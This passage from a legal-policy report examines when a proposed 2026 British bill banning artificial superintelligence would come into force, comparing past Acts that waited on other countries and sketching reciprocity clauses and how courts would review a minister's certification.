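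The 2001 offence restricts the government much less than the 1998 Act would. Section 48 allows the Secretary of State to authorise acts that would otherwise be criminal, and Britain needs this power to keep its own nuclear weapons. The 1998 Act gives no power to authorise explosions. It protects the Crown from prosecution, but it would let the High Court declare a government test unlawful. Parliament therefore acted at once against terrorists and other private offenders, but the legal limit on the government's own testing was still not in force.

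### What the successful Acts had in common

| Act | Foreign condition in the Act | Other countries needed | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal Fishery Act 1875 | Yes | Five in practice | 17 months | Took effect |
| Treaties of Washington Act 1922 | No | Four | 15 months | Took effect |
| Foreign Judgments Act 1933 | Yes | One at a time | About three years to the 1936 orders | Took effect by country |
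| Patents Act 1977, sections 86 and 87 | No | Eight | 27 years | Repealed unused |
| Nuclear Explosions Act 1998 | No | 43 | 28 years so far | Dormant |
| Antarctic Act 2013, Part 1 | No | 27 | 13 years so far | Dormant |

The clearest difference is the number of countries that had to act. The sealing and warship laws depended on no more than five others, and the judgments Act on one at a time. The other three depended on between eight and 43. The Washington treaty took effect even though all five signatories had to agree. They all had large navies and could save a great deal of money, whereas several countries can delay the Antarctic annex without losing much.

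Another reason the sealing Act came into force quickly is that ministers could accept other countries' promises to act. The later treaties required formal ratification, which in many countries needs a vote in parliament, and Britain then waited for the last country to ratify. Sweden's Antarctic law and the 2001 nuclear offence show that a government can choose not to wait if it wants the result enough.

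Both Acts with a written condition about foreign action took effect, but the wording probably contributed little. Neither Act obliged ministers to act once the condition was met. The sealing Act made it "lawful" for them to make an order, and the judgments Act provides that they "may". The conditions specified what ministers should look for, but in both cases ministers already wanted to go ahead.

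Six cases are too few to support a firm rule. They are also hand-picked, and long delays attract more attention than Acts that start on time. Some treaty legislation does not wait for other countries. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for example, came into force in September 1996, seven months before the international convention it implemented.

A ban on superintelligence would have some of the advantages of the 1922 Act, since only a few countries have companies capable of building the most advanced AI, and the ban would mainly restrict private firms. But foreign governments could watch a shipyard during the years it took to build a battleship, and they would find it much harder to see what a company was doing inside a data centre. A ban that waited for the United States, China and a few others would depend on a group about the size of the one at Washington, but if it waited for every country,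 a government with no AI industry could delay it by neglecting to ratify, as some have with the Antarctic annex.

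## What does the 2026 British bill to ban superintelligence say about commencement?

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would come into force three months after Royal Assent, without a ministerial commencement order and regardless of what other countries had done. It would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, but the British ban would come first. Ministers could still delay much of the bill's practical effect, because several of its rules would have no content until ministers made regulations. The bill does not have the government's support and is very unlikely to become law.

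### ControlAI's draft

ControlAI, a non-profit group that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The group's page *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". The full draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, was online by late May 2026.

Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the bill in the Commons on 8 September. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) records that he used a Ten Minute Rule motion, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law.

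Sobel's bill appears to match the May draft in substance. The definition of superintelligence quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a law firm's report on his speech, is the same as the draft's except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities". The firm's summary of the offences and of the duty to seek a treaty also fits the draft, and contains nothing to suggest that the start date has changed. Parliament lists the bill under a shorter title, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. An exact comparison may have to wait because, as Parallel Parliament explains, a bill at this stage needs only a title and a short summary, and its sponsor may not have tabled a full text.

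### What the bill would ban

Clause 3 of the draft defines an "artificial superintelligence system" (ASI system) as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence.

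This definition does not depend on how anyone builds the system, so a company could not escape the ban by inventing a new training method. But a prosecutor would have to prove what the system could do to the state, preferably before it caused any harm. The definition may also be wider than it looks, because a system that could disable the intelligence services' networks might meet it without surpassing people at much else.

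Clause 7 contains the main offence, which would be intentionally doing work designed to develop an ASI system or help develop one. Reckless work would also be an offence if it carried a substantial risk of that result and a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have gone ahead. Someone accused of intentional development could not plead that the work was meant to bring benefits or followed a voluntary safety code.

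Clause 9 would make it an offence to intentionally deploy or operate an ASI system. Clause 14 covers an earlier stage, intentional work on an "ASI precursor accelerant", which is a scientific or technical goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The draft requires the minister to list automated AI research as one such goal, meaning research in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training other AI systems. Clause 14 could therefore affect work that a company regarded as ordinary product development.

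An individual convicted under any of these clauses could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, data, code and hardware, and would normally order them destroyed. The prohibitions would bind the Crown, and ministers could not authorise exceptions, as they can for the 2001 offence on nuclear weapons.

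Under clause 38 of the bill, a person commits an offence only if a substantial part of the technical, computing, operational or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. A British company could therefore do the same work entirely abroad without committing the offence. The dormant Nuclear Explosions Act 1998 does not have this gap.

### Three months after Royal Assent

Clause 40 would bring the whole Act into force three months after the day of Royal Assent. If the King approved the bill on 1 March 2027, the ban would apply from 1 June. This wait is a month longer than the usual minimum, and there is no power to extend it.

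This clause is automatic, so a minister who disliked the ban could not keep it from taking effect by doing nothing, as ministers have with the Easter Act. A minister also could not keep moving the date, as ministers did with the 1914 Act on safety at sea. To prevent the ban from taking effect, the government would have to persuade Parliament to pass another Act within three months.

A fixed date also prevents ministers from holding back a faulty law while Parliament repairs it, as they did with the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010. ControlAI's draft has some faults. For example, clause 20 sets the penalty for an offence under "section 13(7)", but that subsection is about reviewing a government assessment, and the offence is in subsection (9). Parliament would probably correct these faults while considering the bill, but any it missed would come into force with the rest of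 the Act.

The international part of the bill has a separate timetable. Under clause 32, the Home Secretary, who would be responsible for the whole Act, "must seek to secure" an agreement to prohibit ASI systems worldwide. The agreement should include inspection and enforcement, allow other countries to join later, and provide for measures to persuade those that stay out.

Under clause 33, the Home Secretary would have to host or co-host at least one international meeting of ministers in each half of the year. The draft names only the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the Home Secretary would choose which other governments to approach. The Home Secretary would also have to report to Parliament each year on the attempt to negotiate an agreement. The first report would set out the government's aims and suggest where to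 pursue them.

These duties only require the minister to try, so a minister who held the meetings, made reasonable proposals and reported failure would have complied. A failed negotiation would still leave the British ban in force, because clause 40 does not mention clause 32. The government chose the opposite order for the Antarctic liability rules.

The draft gives ministers no power to withdraw the ban if other countries refuse to follow, although ministers could withdraw the sealing order of 1876. Parliament would have to repeal or amend the ban.

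No one appears to have published a British bill that would ban superintelligence only once other countries had done so. To turn ControlAI's draft into a conditional ban, Parliament would have to replace clause 40 but could leave the definition and the offences unchanged.

### Rules that would wait for regulations

The Act would start on a fixed date, but much of it depends on what the draft calls precursors. Each type of precursor needs regulations. Precursor resources are measurable inputs, above all "compute", the computing capacity of chips and machines designed mainly for AI. Precursor skills are abilities that indicate a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The minister must list four of these: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Precursor accelerants are the research goals covered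 by clause 14.

| Part of the draft | What the minister must do before it has full effect | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 7 and 9: developing, deploying or operating an ASI system | Nothing | In force after three months |
| Clause 12: monitoring suppliers of computing capacity | List compute as a resource and designate suppliers | None |
| Clause 13: precautions for AI developers | List the skills, publish an assessment and set the precautions | None |
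| Clause 14: work on accelerants | List automated AI research | None |
| Clauses 23 and 24: protection for people who report problems | Make regulations | Six months after Royal Assent |
| Clause 34: emergency plans | Prepare the plans | Six months after Royal Assent |

Clause 14 is the clearest example of a provision that could be in force but have no effect. An accelerant is a goal "of a description specified in regulations", so until the minister made those regulations, nothing would count as an accelerant and nobody could commit the offence. An official list of uncommenced law would not include the clause, because it would already be in force.

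The main offence in clause 7 would apply from the first day, but it would be harder to prove until the minister made regulations listing the precursor skills. Once a skill was listed, an activity designed to improve it materially would count as helping to develop an ASI system. A court would also presume a substantial risk if someone's work had improved a listed skill. Without the list, a prosecutor would have to prove the purpose or the risk, and the company would probably say it was only building a better product.

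From the start, the minister could send inspectors into a company on reasonable suspicion of a clause 7 offence, or order it to suspend work that risked contributing to an ASI system. But the power to give an emergency direction, which requires no suspected breach of the law, depends on a precursor skill reaching a dangerous level, so it would have no effect until the minister had listed the skills.

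The precautions in clause 13 could take the longest. They would include filtering training data to remove material likely to improve a precursor skill. Before setting them, the minister must give Parliament an assessment of how the dangers might arise, why each precaution should help and why the rules go no further than necessary. This requirement is sensible for rules that could be costly, but a reluctant government could use it to justify another year of research. Even after setting the precautions, the minister would need to make more regulations to fix the fine for ignoring them, and under the draft the minister "may" make those but does not have to.

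Parliament would not have to vote on most of this. The regulations listing the first set of precursors would follow the negative procedure, under which an instrument stands unless either House votes against it. Additions to the lists of skills and accelerants would need an affirmative resolution. The government would therefore almost certainly be the cause of any delay in the first lists.

To avoid delay, ministers could probably make the regulations during the three months after Royal Assent, because section 13 of the Interpretation Act 1978 allows some powers to be used before an Act comes into force. But section 13 would not require them to do so, and the duties in the draft would not bind them until the Act was in force.

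Some of the draft's deadlines create another gap, because the ban would start after three months but the minister would have six months to set up the schemes to protect whistleblowers and people who report their own accidental breaches. A researcher who discovered in the fourth month that a model had become dangerous might have to choose between staying silent and risking prosecution. Parliament could fix this by requiring the schemes to be set up before the ban started.

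If ministers failed to list the precursors, campaigners would have a better case than the unions had in 1995, because the draft says the minister "must" list compute, the four skills and automated AI research, while the commencement clause in the 1995 case said "may". A court would probably expect a minister to carry out a duty with no deadline within a reasonable time, but it might allow a good deal of time for a new and technical subject. A six-month deadline, like the one the draft sets for the reporting schemes, would make the duty much easier to enforce.

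### The bill's progress

Backbench bills rarely become law without government support. Pinsent Masons also attributes their failure to a shortage of parliamentary time. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), MPs often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue. Ten Minute Rule bills also have lower priority than the few bills introduced by backbenchers who win an annual ballot.

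On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government said the bill was not the "right approach", but the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The signatories also asked Burnham to pursue an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. They wanted him to build "a coalition of the willing", which suggests they did not expect every country to join at first.

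The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament listed it twelfth of that day's 28 private members' bills, and a bill so far down the list seldom gets a debate. There is no sign that the Commons debated it or gave it a second reading, and UK Parliament did not list it among the bills for 4 December. It will fall at the end of the parliamentary session unless it completes all its stages by then.

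On 18 November a Commons committee called for legislation on AI. Some kind of AI law therefore has wider support than Sobel's bill, and a minister could respond to the committee without banning anything.

### Acting first or waiting for others

Sobel's main argument for acting first is the danger of developing superintelligent AI inside Britain. He told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep such AI under human control, and that a system developed in the country would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". If he is right, a British ban would remove that danger even if no other country joined. A system built elsewhere would still be dangerous, because it could reach British networks over the internet.

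For that reason, the bill's supporters usually ask for both a domestic ban and a treaty. In the Lords in January 2026, Lord Fairfax urged the government to prevent superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, made the same two demands in the autumn (Mansfield, 2026).

Timing matters to both men's case, because a treaty could take years and a company might build superintelligence before governments agreed. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that the danger of losing control grows the longer governments put off international talks. That is a good reason to begin negotiating soon, but it does not by itself show that Britain would negotiate better with a ban already in force. The Easter Act also gives little reason to expect other countries to follow a British law.

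Ministers have argued for international cooperation on AI in general terms, but have not said that they would accept a ban if other countries adopted one too. In February 2026 Lord Leong, answering for the government in the Lords, said that AI risks cross borders and favoured working through international forums. He also wanted to legislate carefully so that Britain stayed competitive (Parallel Parliament). In July a minister told the Lords that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was supporting the development of international safeguards. In the same answer, the minister promised a "regulation for growth Bill" to help Britain benefit from AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

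Burnham has proposed a "new global code" on AI during Britain's year as chair of the G20. A code could cover much more than superintelligence without prohibiting anything, so it might not meet the demands in the September letter.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has come closer to supporting a reciprocity condition. In a January 2026 Lords debate on an international moratorium, peers heard that he would back a pause if others did too (Parallel Parliament). The strongest reason to wait for others is that a laboratory that stops alone may lose its lead to one with weaker safety rules, which would leave the world no safer. But the condition does not specify how many others must stop, and a laboratory could support a pause in principle while expecting that the condition would never be met.

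In an official answer in December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that there was much uncertainty about superintelligence and AI with general human-level abilities, but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). At the Labour conference in autumn 2026, he gave a different reason for not legislating. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

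The claim about copyright is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on its own or licensed material. If a developer copies other people's work without permission, the owners may sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. In Getty Images' case against the image-generator company Stability AI, which Breese also describes, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A well-funded company can buy the licences it needs, and copyright law has nothing to do with whether the resulting system is safe.

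Narayan's claim about data centres is also hard to reconcile with the government's concern for competitiveness. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a ban would do little harm to the country's competitiveness, and Britain would have less reason to wait for others before passing one.

The harm to Britain might be greater than Narayan's argument implies. A team at Google DeepMind's London headquarters could design a system and train it in another country's data centres. Under clause 38, that could be an offence if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain. The company might then move the team abroad, and Britain would lose the jobs without preventing the system from being built. A reciprocity condition would reduce that risk, but until other countries acted, it would leave the London team free to continue the work that Sobel wants to stop.

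## How would a reciprocity condition work, and who would decide that it was met?

A reciprocity condition would keep a British ban on superintelligence out of force until certain other countries had adopted a matching rule. In most versions, a minister would decide whether they had done so and record the decision in a formal certification. Parliament could instead tie the ban to a public event, such as a treaty taking effect, so that ministers would not need to certify anything. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists, and neither the United States nor China has banned superintelligence.

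### Four model clauses

The four clauses below are illustrations that no one has put to Parliament. Any one of them could replace clause 40 of ControlAI's draft, which would start the ban three months after Royal Assent. Where they mention "the reciprocity condition", another section of the Act would define it.

A discretionary clause leaves the date to the minister:

> *Illustration.* This Act comes into force on such day as the Secretary of State ...

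A government that wanted reciprocity under this ordinary formula would have to adopt it as a policy, as ministers have with the Antarctic liability rules. A later minister could drop the policy and bring the ban into force without reciprocity.

A certification clause turns the policy into a legal condition:

An Act could, for example, let the Secretary of State set its commencement date by regulations, but only after certifying that the reciprocity condition is met.

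A minister who made the regulations without certifying that the condition was met would act unlawfully, and an AI company could ask a court to quash them. The condition would therefore restrain a government eager for the ban as well as one that disliked it, because ministers could no longer choose to act before other countries.

A duty clause takes away the minister's choice after certification:

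> *Illustration.* The Secretary of State must by regulations bring this Act into force within 30 days of certifying that the reciprocity condition is met.

The clause has to fix the day the ban starts as well as the day the minister signs the regulations. If it only required the minister to make regulations within 30 days, the minister could comply by making regulations that start the ban in 2040.

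An automatic clause needs no decision about commencement at all:

> *Illustration.* This Act comes into force on the day on which the [name of treaty] enters into force.

Parliament used this form in the Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024, which came into force on the same day as Britain's treaty with Rwanda. Parliament could name the treaty because the two governments had already signed it. No treaty on superintelligence exists yet for an Act to name. If Parliament let a minister fill in the name later, the minister would again decide whether the Act came into force. If the Act described the treaty by its contents, someone would have to judge whether a particular treaty fitted the description.

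| Clause | Who could block the ban | What a court could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | The minister, by never appointing a day | The duty to keep commencement under review |
| Certification | Foreign governments, by not acting; the minister, by not certifying or by certifying and then appointing no day | The rule against starting early, and a lawful decision about certification |
| Duty | Foreign governments, by not acting; the minister, by not certifying | The 30-day deadline, once the minister has certified |
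| Automatic | Any government whose ratification the treaty needs, possibly including Britain's | The ban itself, in a prosecution, from the day the treaty takes effect |

The 30-day deadline would give campaigners something close to the order that the trade unions failed to get in the Fire Brigades Union case. A court would probably first declare that the minister had broken the law, since governments normally comply with a declaration, and would consider a mandatory order only if the minister still refused.

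Even under the automatic clause, British ministers could stop the ban by not ratifying the treaty, if the treaty could not take effect without Britain. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but does not oblige it to ratify afterwards.

### What the condition has to specify

MPs objected to Lord Hugh Cecil's Easter amendment in 1928 because no Home Secretary could have found out whether a date was acceptable to all Christendom. A minister who had to certify that "other countries" had "banned superintelligence" would face much the same problem. The Act would need to specify which countries count, whether their bans must be set in law, how closely their rules must match Britain's, and what evidence of enforcement is enough.

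The companies with the strongest AI models are American and their closest rivals are Chinese, so the shortest useful list of countries that must agree is the United States and China. With only those two listed, a company could move its work to a third country. Parliament could let ministers add countries, but a minister who opposed the ban could then block it by adding one that would never agree.

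A country might stop building superintelligence without any law against it, for instance because its companies had agreed to stop. That would reduce the danger just as well while it lasted, but a voluntary halt has no clear starting date and can end without notice. A law has a text and a date, but Parliament would still have to specify which kinds of law met the condition, because an American president can restrict companies by an executive order that the next president can revoke, and Chinese ministries can issue binding rules without waiting for the national legislature.

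Two reciprocity conditions could block each other. If Congress passed a ban that would start only when Britain's was in force, and Britain's could start only when the American one was in force, neither ban would ever begin. Ministers avoided this with the seal fishery in 1876 because Parliament had let them count states that "will make" matching rules. A modern condition could likewise count a foreign ban whose only remaining condition was that Britain's be in force.

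This is a realistic worry, because Americans are having the same argument. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

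Sanders and Casar's bill also shows how hard it is to match one ban to another. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system need meet only one. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the American government. ControlAI's draft instead uses the test of whether a system could defeat British authorities such as the armed forces and police.

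A system as capable as a person at most office work could be illegal under the American bill but legal under the British one, if it posed no threat to the state. A narrower system built to disable police networks could be illegal in Britain but fall outside both American definitions. If the condition required identical scope, neither country's ban would qualify as a match for the other's. If it required the foreign ban to be at least as wide as Britain's, a lawyer could cite the police example to argue that the American ban was too narrow. The American bill would probably pass a test of "substantially the same" effect, but that test would leave more to the minister's judgment.

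The lists of warning signs differ too. Roll Call reports that the American bill would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The British draft's list includes attacking computer systems and acquiring money. Requiring all of these to match would give a reluctant minister many reasons to refuse, so the condition would work better if only the central prohibition had to match.

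Laws in two countries could use the same term but differ in scope. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), President Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump has said that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". An American law on "superintelligence" might therefore regulate ordinary chatbots without prohibiting anything the British Parliament meant to prohibit.

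Enforcement is harder to judge than the text of a law. If a country has prosecuted no one, its companies may all be complying, or the authorities may not be checking. Better evidence would be a regulator with enough specialists, a legal right to enter data centres and a record of using that right. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Without such inspections, Britain would have to rely on what foreign governments reported and on its own intelligence, much of which ministers could not publish.

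*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading models and found early, measurable signs of the abilities that could let AI escape human control. But the developers of those models had released them for anyone to download, and a country secretly breaking a ban would presumably keep its model to itself.

### A start date that anyone can check

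The British draft carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, so developers would need to know the day their work became a crime. Lord Bingham said in *R v Rimmington* (2005) that the law has to be clear enough for a person "to know what conduct is forbidden before he does it".

An automatic clause could easily fail that test. Suppose the ban started automatically "when the United States and China have effective prohibitions on superintelligence". Congress's ban takes effect on 1 March, and China publishes its rules on 10 April but exempts some military laboratories. A researcher in London who is still working on 15 April cannot know whether this is an offence. At a trial, experts on Chinese law called by each side would disagree about the exemption, and the court would have to decide months later whether the ban had been in force that day.

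A treaty's entry into force is a much better event to use. A depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the official documents, receives each ratification and announces the date the treaty will take effect. The announcement can also give people time to prepare. The Paris climate agreement, for example, reached the required number of ratifications on 5 October 2016 and took effect 30 days later, on 4 November.

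But the treaty would have to set the right threshold for entry into force. If any 20 ratifications were enough, the treaty could take effect, and the British ban could start, without countries that mattered, such as the United States or China. Entry into force would also prove only that governments had accepted an obligation, so the automatic clause would provide a start date that no one could dispute but no check on whether governments were keeping their promises.

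Certification can set a clear start date even when it is uncertain whether the condition has been met, because the minister publishes regulations that name the day. But someone accused of developing superintelligence could argue in a criminal court that the minister was wrong to certify, so the regulations had no legal effect and the ban never started. In 1998, in a case about smoking on a train, the House of Lords confirmed that a defendant can usually argue that the rules behind a charge are invalid.

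Parliament could prevent such arguments by making the certificate conclusive, as it has done for simple facts about treaties. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, an Order in Council declaring that a state has joined the New York Convention on arbitration is conclusive evidence that it has. Anyone can check that fact against a public list, so a mistake is unlikely. A minister's opinion about how well China enforces its laws is far more likely to be wrong, and if it were conclusive, a court could send someone to prison because of the mistake.

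### How courts would review the minister's judgment

If the certificate were not conclusive, campaigners could challenge a refusal to certify and companies could challenge a decision to certify. Both groups would rely on two cases that do not concern foreign affairs.

In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained that the board that bought their milk paid them too little compared with farmers elsewhere. An Act allowed the minister to send such complaints to an investigating committee, but he refused, partly because people would then expect him to act on the committee's findings. The House of Lords ruled that he had to reconsider. Lord Reid said that Parliament had given the minister his discretion "to promote the policy and objects of the Act", so he could not use it to defeat them.

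Under this rule, a minister who accepted that the United States and China had met the condition could not lawfully refuse to certify because the ban would discourage investment. Investment has no bearing on whether two foreign countries have passed a law. Under the certification clause, however, the minister could sign the certificate and then cite the cost to industry as a reason for not appointing a day. Campaigners would reply that Parliament wanted the ban to start once other countries had joined it, so this refusal defeated Parliament's purpose too. Their argument would be stronger than the Fire Brigades Union's, because the reciprocity condition would itself be evidence of when Parliament wanted the Act to start, but the word "may" would still count against them.

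The farmers in *Padfield* did not get their money. The minister sent their complaint to the committee, which agreed with them, but he declined to follow its advice.

*Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977) concerned how much a minister has to find out before acting. In May 1976 the Conservatives won control of the council in Tameside, near Manchester, and dropped the previous Labour council's plan to end selection at the local grammar schools that September. The Education Secretary could intervene if he was "satisfied" that a council was acting unreasonably, and he ordered Tameside to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords held the order unlawful because he had no adequate grounds for thinking the council unreasonable. Lord Diplock said the court had to ask whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself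 with the relevant information".

A minister who certified by relying on a friendly statement after a summit, without asking officials to examine the other country's law, would probably fail this test. So would a minister who refused to certify without asking whether a new foreign law existed. But the test is not very demanding, because later judges have usually let the minister decide how much inquiry is enough, unless that decision is irrational.

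The courts are more cautious still when a decision depends on foreign governments, but they sometimes intervene. In 2019 the Court of Appeal considered British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen. Ministers had to refuse an export licence if there was a clear risk that the arms might be used in serious violations of the laws of war. The court found it irrational that they had not tried to assess whether the Saudi-led coalition had already committed such violations. Ministers then made the assessment, described the possible violations as isolated incidents and resumed granting licences in July 2020. The High Court rejected a second challenge in 2023.

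In June 2025, the High Court dismissed a challenge over British parts for F-35 fighter aircraft because some of the parts could reach Israel. It held that ministers, who answer to Parliament and the voters, should decide whether Britain withdraws from an international defence programme. Deciding whether China was honouring a ban on superintelligence would involve similar questions of intelligence and diplomacy. Judges might hear the secret evidence in a closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer would act for the campaigners challenging the decision but could not freely discuss the evidence with them.

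Parliament could invite closer review by changing a few words. If the minister must certify when "satisfied that" the condition is met, the court reviews the minister's reasoning, but if the minister must certify when the condition "is met", a court may decide the question for itself. In 2009 the Supreme Court read an Act on children's services in this second way and held that judges must decide whether a young asylum seeker is a child, even though the council had already decided. Judges could decide in the same way whether a foreign statute is in force, because British courts regularly hear expert evidence about foreign law. They would be much less willing to decide for themselves whether a foreign government was secretly breaking that statute.

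### A duty that might never begin

In the duty clause, which looks the strictest of the clauses that involve a minister, the 30 days start only when the minister certifies. The model wording does not require the minister to certify, or even to consider the question. A government could therefore leave the ban dormant without missing any deadline.

The duty clause might also make ministers less willing to certify that the condition was met, because certifying would force the government to start prosecuting British companies within a month. A minister who was unsure about the ban would have good reason to keep asking for more evidence. Under the certification clause, the same minister could certify, take credit for the diplomacy and still control the date.

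A court would probably fill part of this gap. A judge could hold that the duty to review in the Fire Brigades Union case also applies to the power to certify, since that power, like the one in that case, exists to bring an Act into force. But after the 2022 armed forces case, a minister could probably satisfy such a duty by deciding that the evidence was incomplete and promising to look again.

The Northern Ireland Act 1998 contains a duty with a similar weakness. The Secretary of State must call a referendum on Irish unity if it appears likely that a majority would vote for it. The Act does not specify whether opinion polls, election results or other evidence would show this. Raymond McCord, a campaigner for victims of the Northern Ireland conflict, asked the courts to make the government adopt and publish a policy on the question. The Court of Appeal in Belfast refused in 2020. It is very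 difficult to show that the duty has begun as long as the minister believes in good faith that a majority is unlikely.

Evidence about AI could be even less conclusive. A minister can always say that a foreign government might be hiding something, and no amount of openness could fully rule that out. If the condition requires "effective enforcement" without defining the term, a government acting in good faith might also never feel sure enough to sign.

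### The condition in December 2026

The American bill comes closest to a matching ban. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had made safety rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being built anywhere. If Congress passed it, a British minister would have a good case for certifying that the United States had a suitable law, but would have no evidence of enforcement until the new department was working.

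The bill is still only a proposal. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, gave it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, and there is no sign that either chamber has voted on it. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto it. In the week the sponsors unveiled the bill, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

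Trump's talks with China's President Xi Jinping have not produced a limit either. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires a company in either country to stop doing anything.

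The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Thorbecke notes that China's official account gave the subject one line, which included the phrase "always under human control".

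Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the most specific claim, which was that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. Even a detailed agreement of this kind would restrict only how armed forces use AI, so a country could keep a person in charge of every missile launch while its companies built superintelligence. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, which is hard to combine with stopping.

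China is planning a comprehensive AI law, but its contents are unknown. On 3 November the state planning agency announced plans to speed up the legislation. China still had no single national law on AI, according to a report the next day by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The law is supposed to cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, which could mean requiring safety tests and registration while leaving companies free to build them. A government policy document added loss of control to its list of AI risks in September, so the law might address superintelligence, though listing the risk is still far from prohibiting such systems.

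Chinese companies are also publishing more about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis that found developers had published a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Since then, Tencent has released an 81-page report on its latest model, with outside assessments of the most serious risks, and Moonshot has reduced its latest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A condition based on practice could take such changes into account. But these changes make models safer to release, and neither company has agreed to stop short of superintelligence.

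On these facts, a minister could start the ban only under the discretionary clause, which does not require other countries to do anything. Under the certification clause, the minister would have no evidence for certifying that both countries had banned superintelligence, and a company would probably persuade a court to quash the certificate. The 30 days in the duty clause would not have begun, and there would be no treaty to trigger the automatic clause.

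A loosely worded condition might produce a different answer. If it required only that the United States and China had "agreed to keep AI under human control", a minister who wanted the ban could cite the statements from Shenzhen and certify that the condition was met. The duty clause would then bring the ban into force within 30 days, while American and Chinese companies carried on as before. Another minister could read the same statements as empty diplomacy and refuse, and a court might well accept either decision.

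Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Another joint statement there would not start a ban under the automatic clause, even if it mentioned superintelligence. Governments would have to agree and ratify a treaty, which the US Constitution allows the president to do only if two thirds of the senators present approve. A signed promise by both presidents to ban superintelligence could matter sooner under the duty clause, but only if Parliament had allowed promises to count and a British minister was willing to certify that this one did.

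## Would a conditional ban bind a later government?

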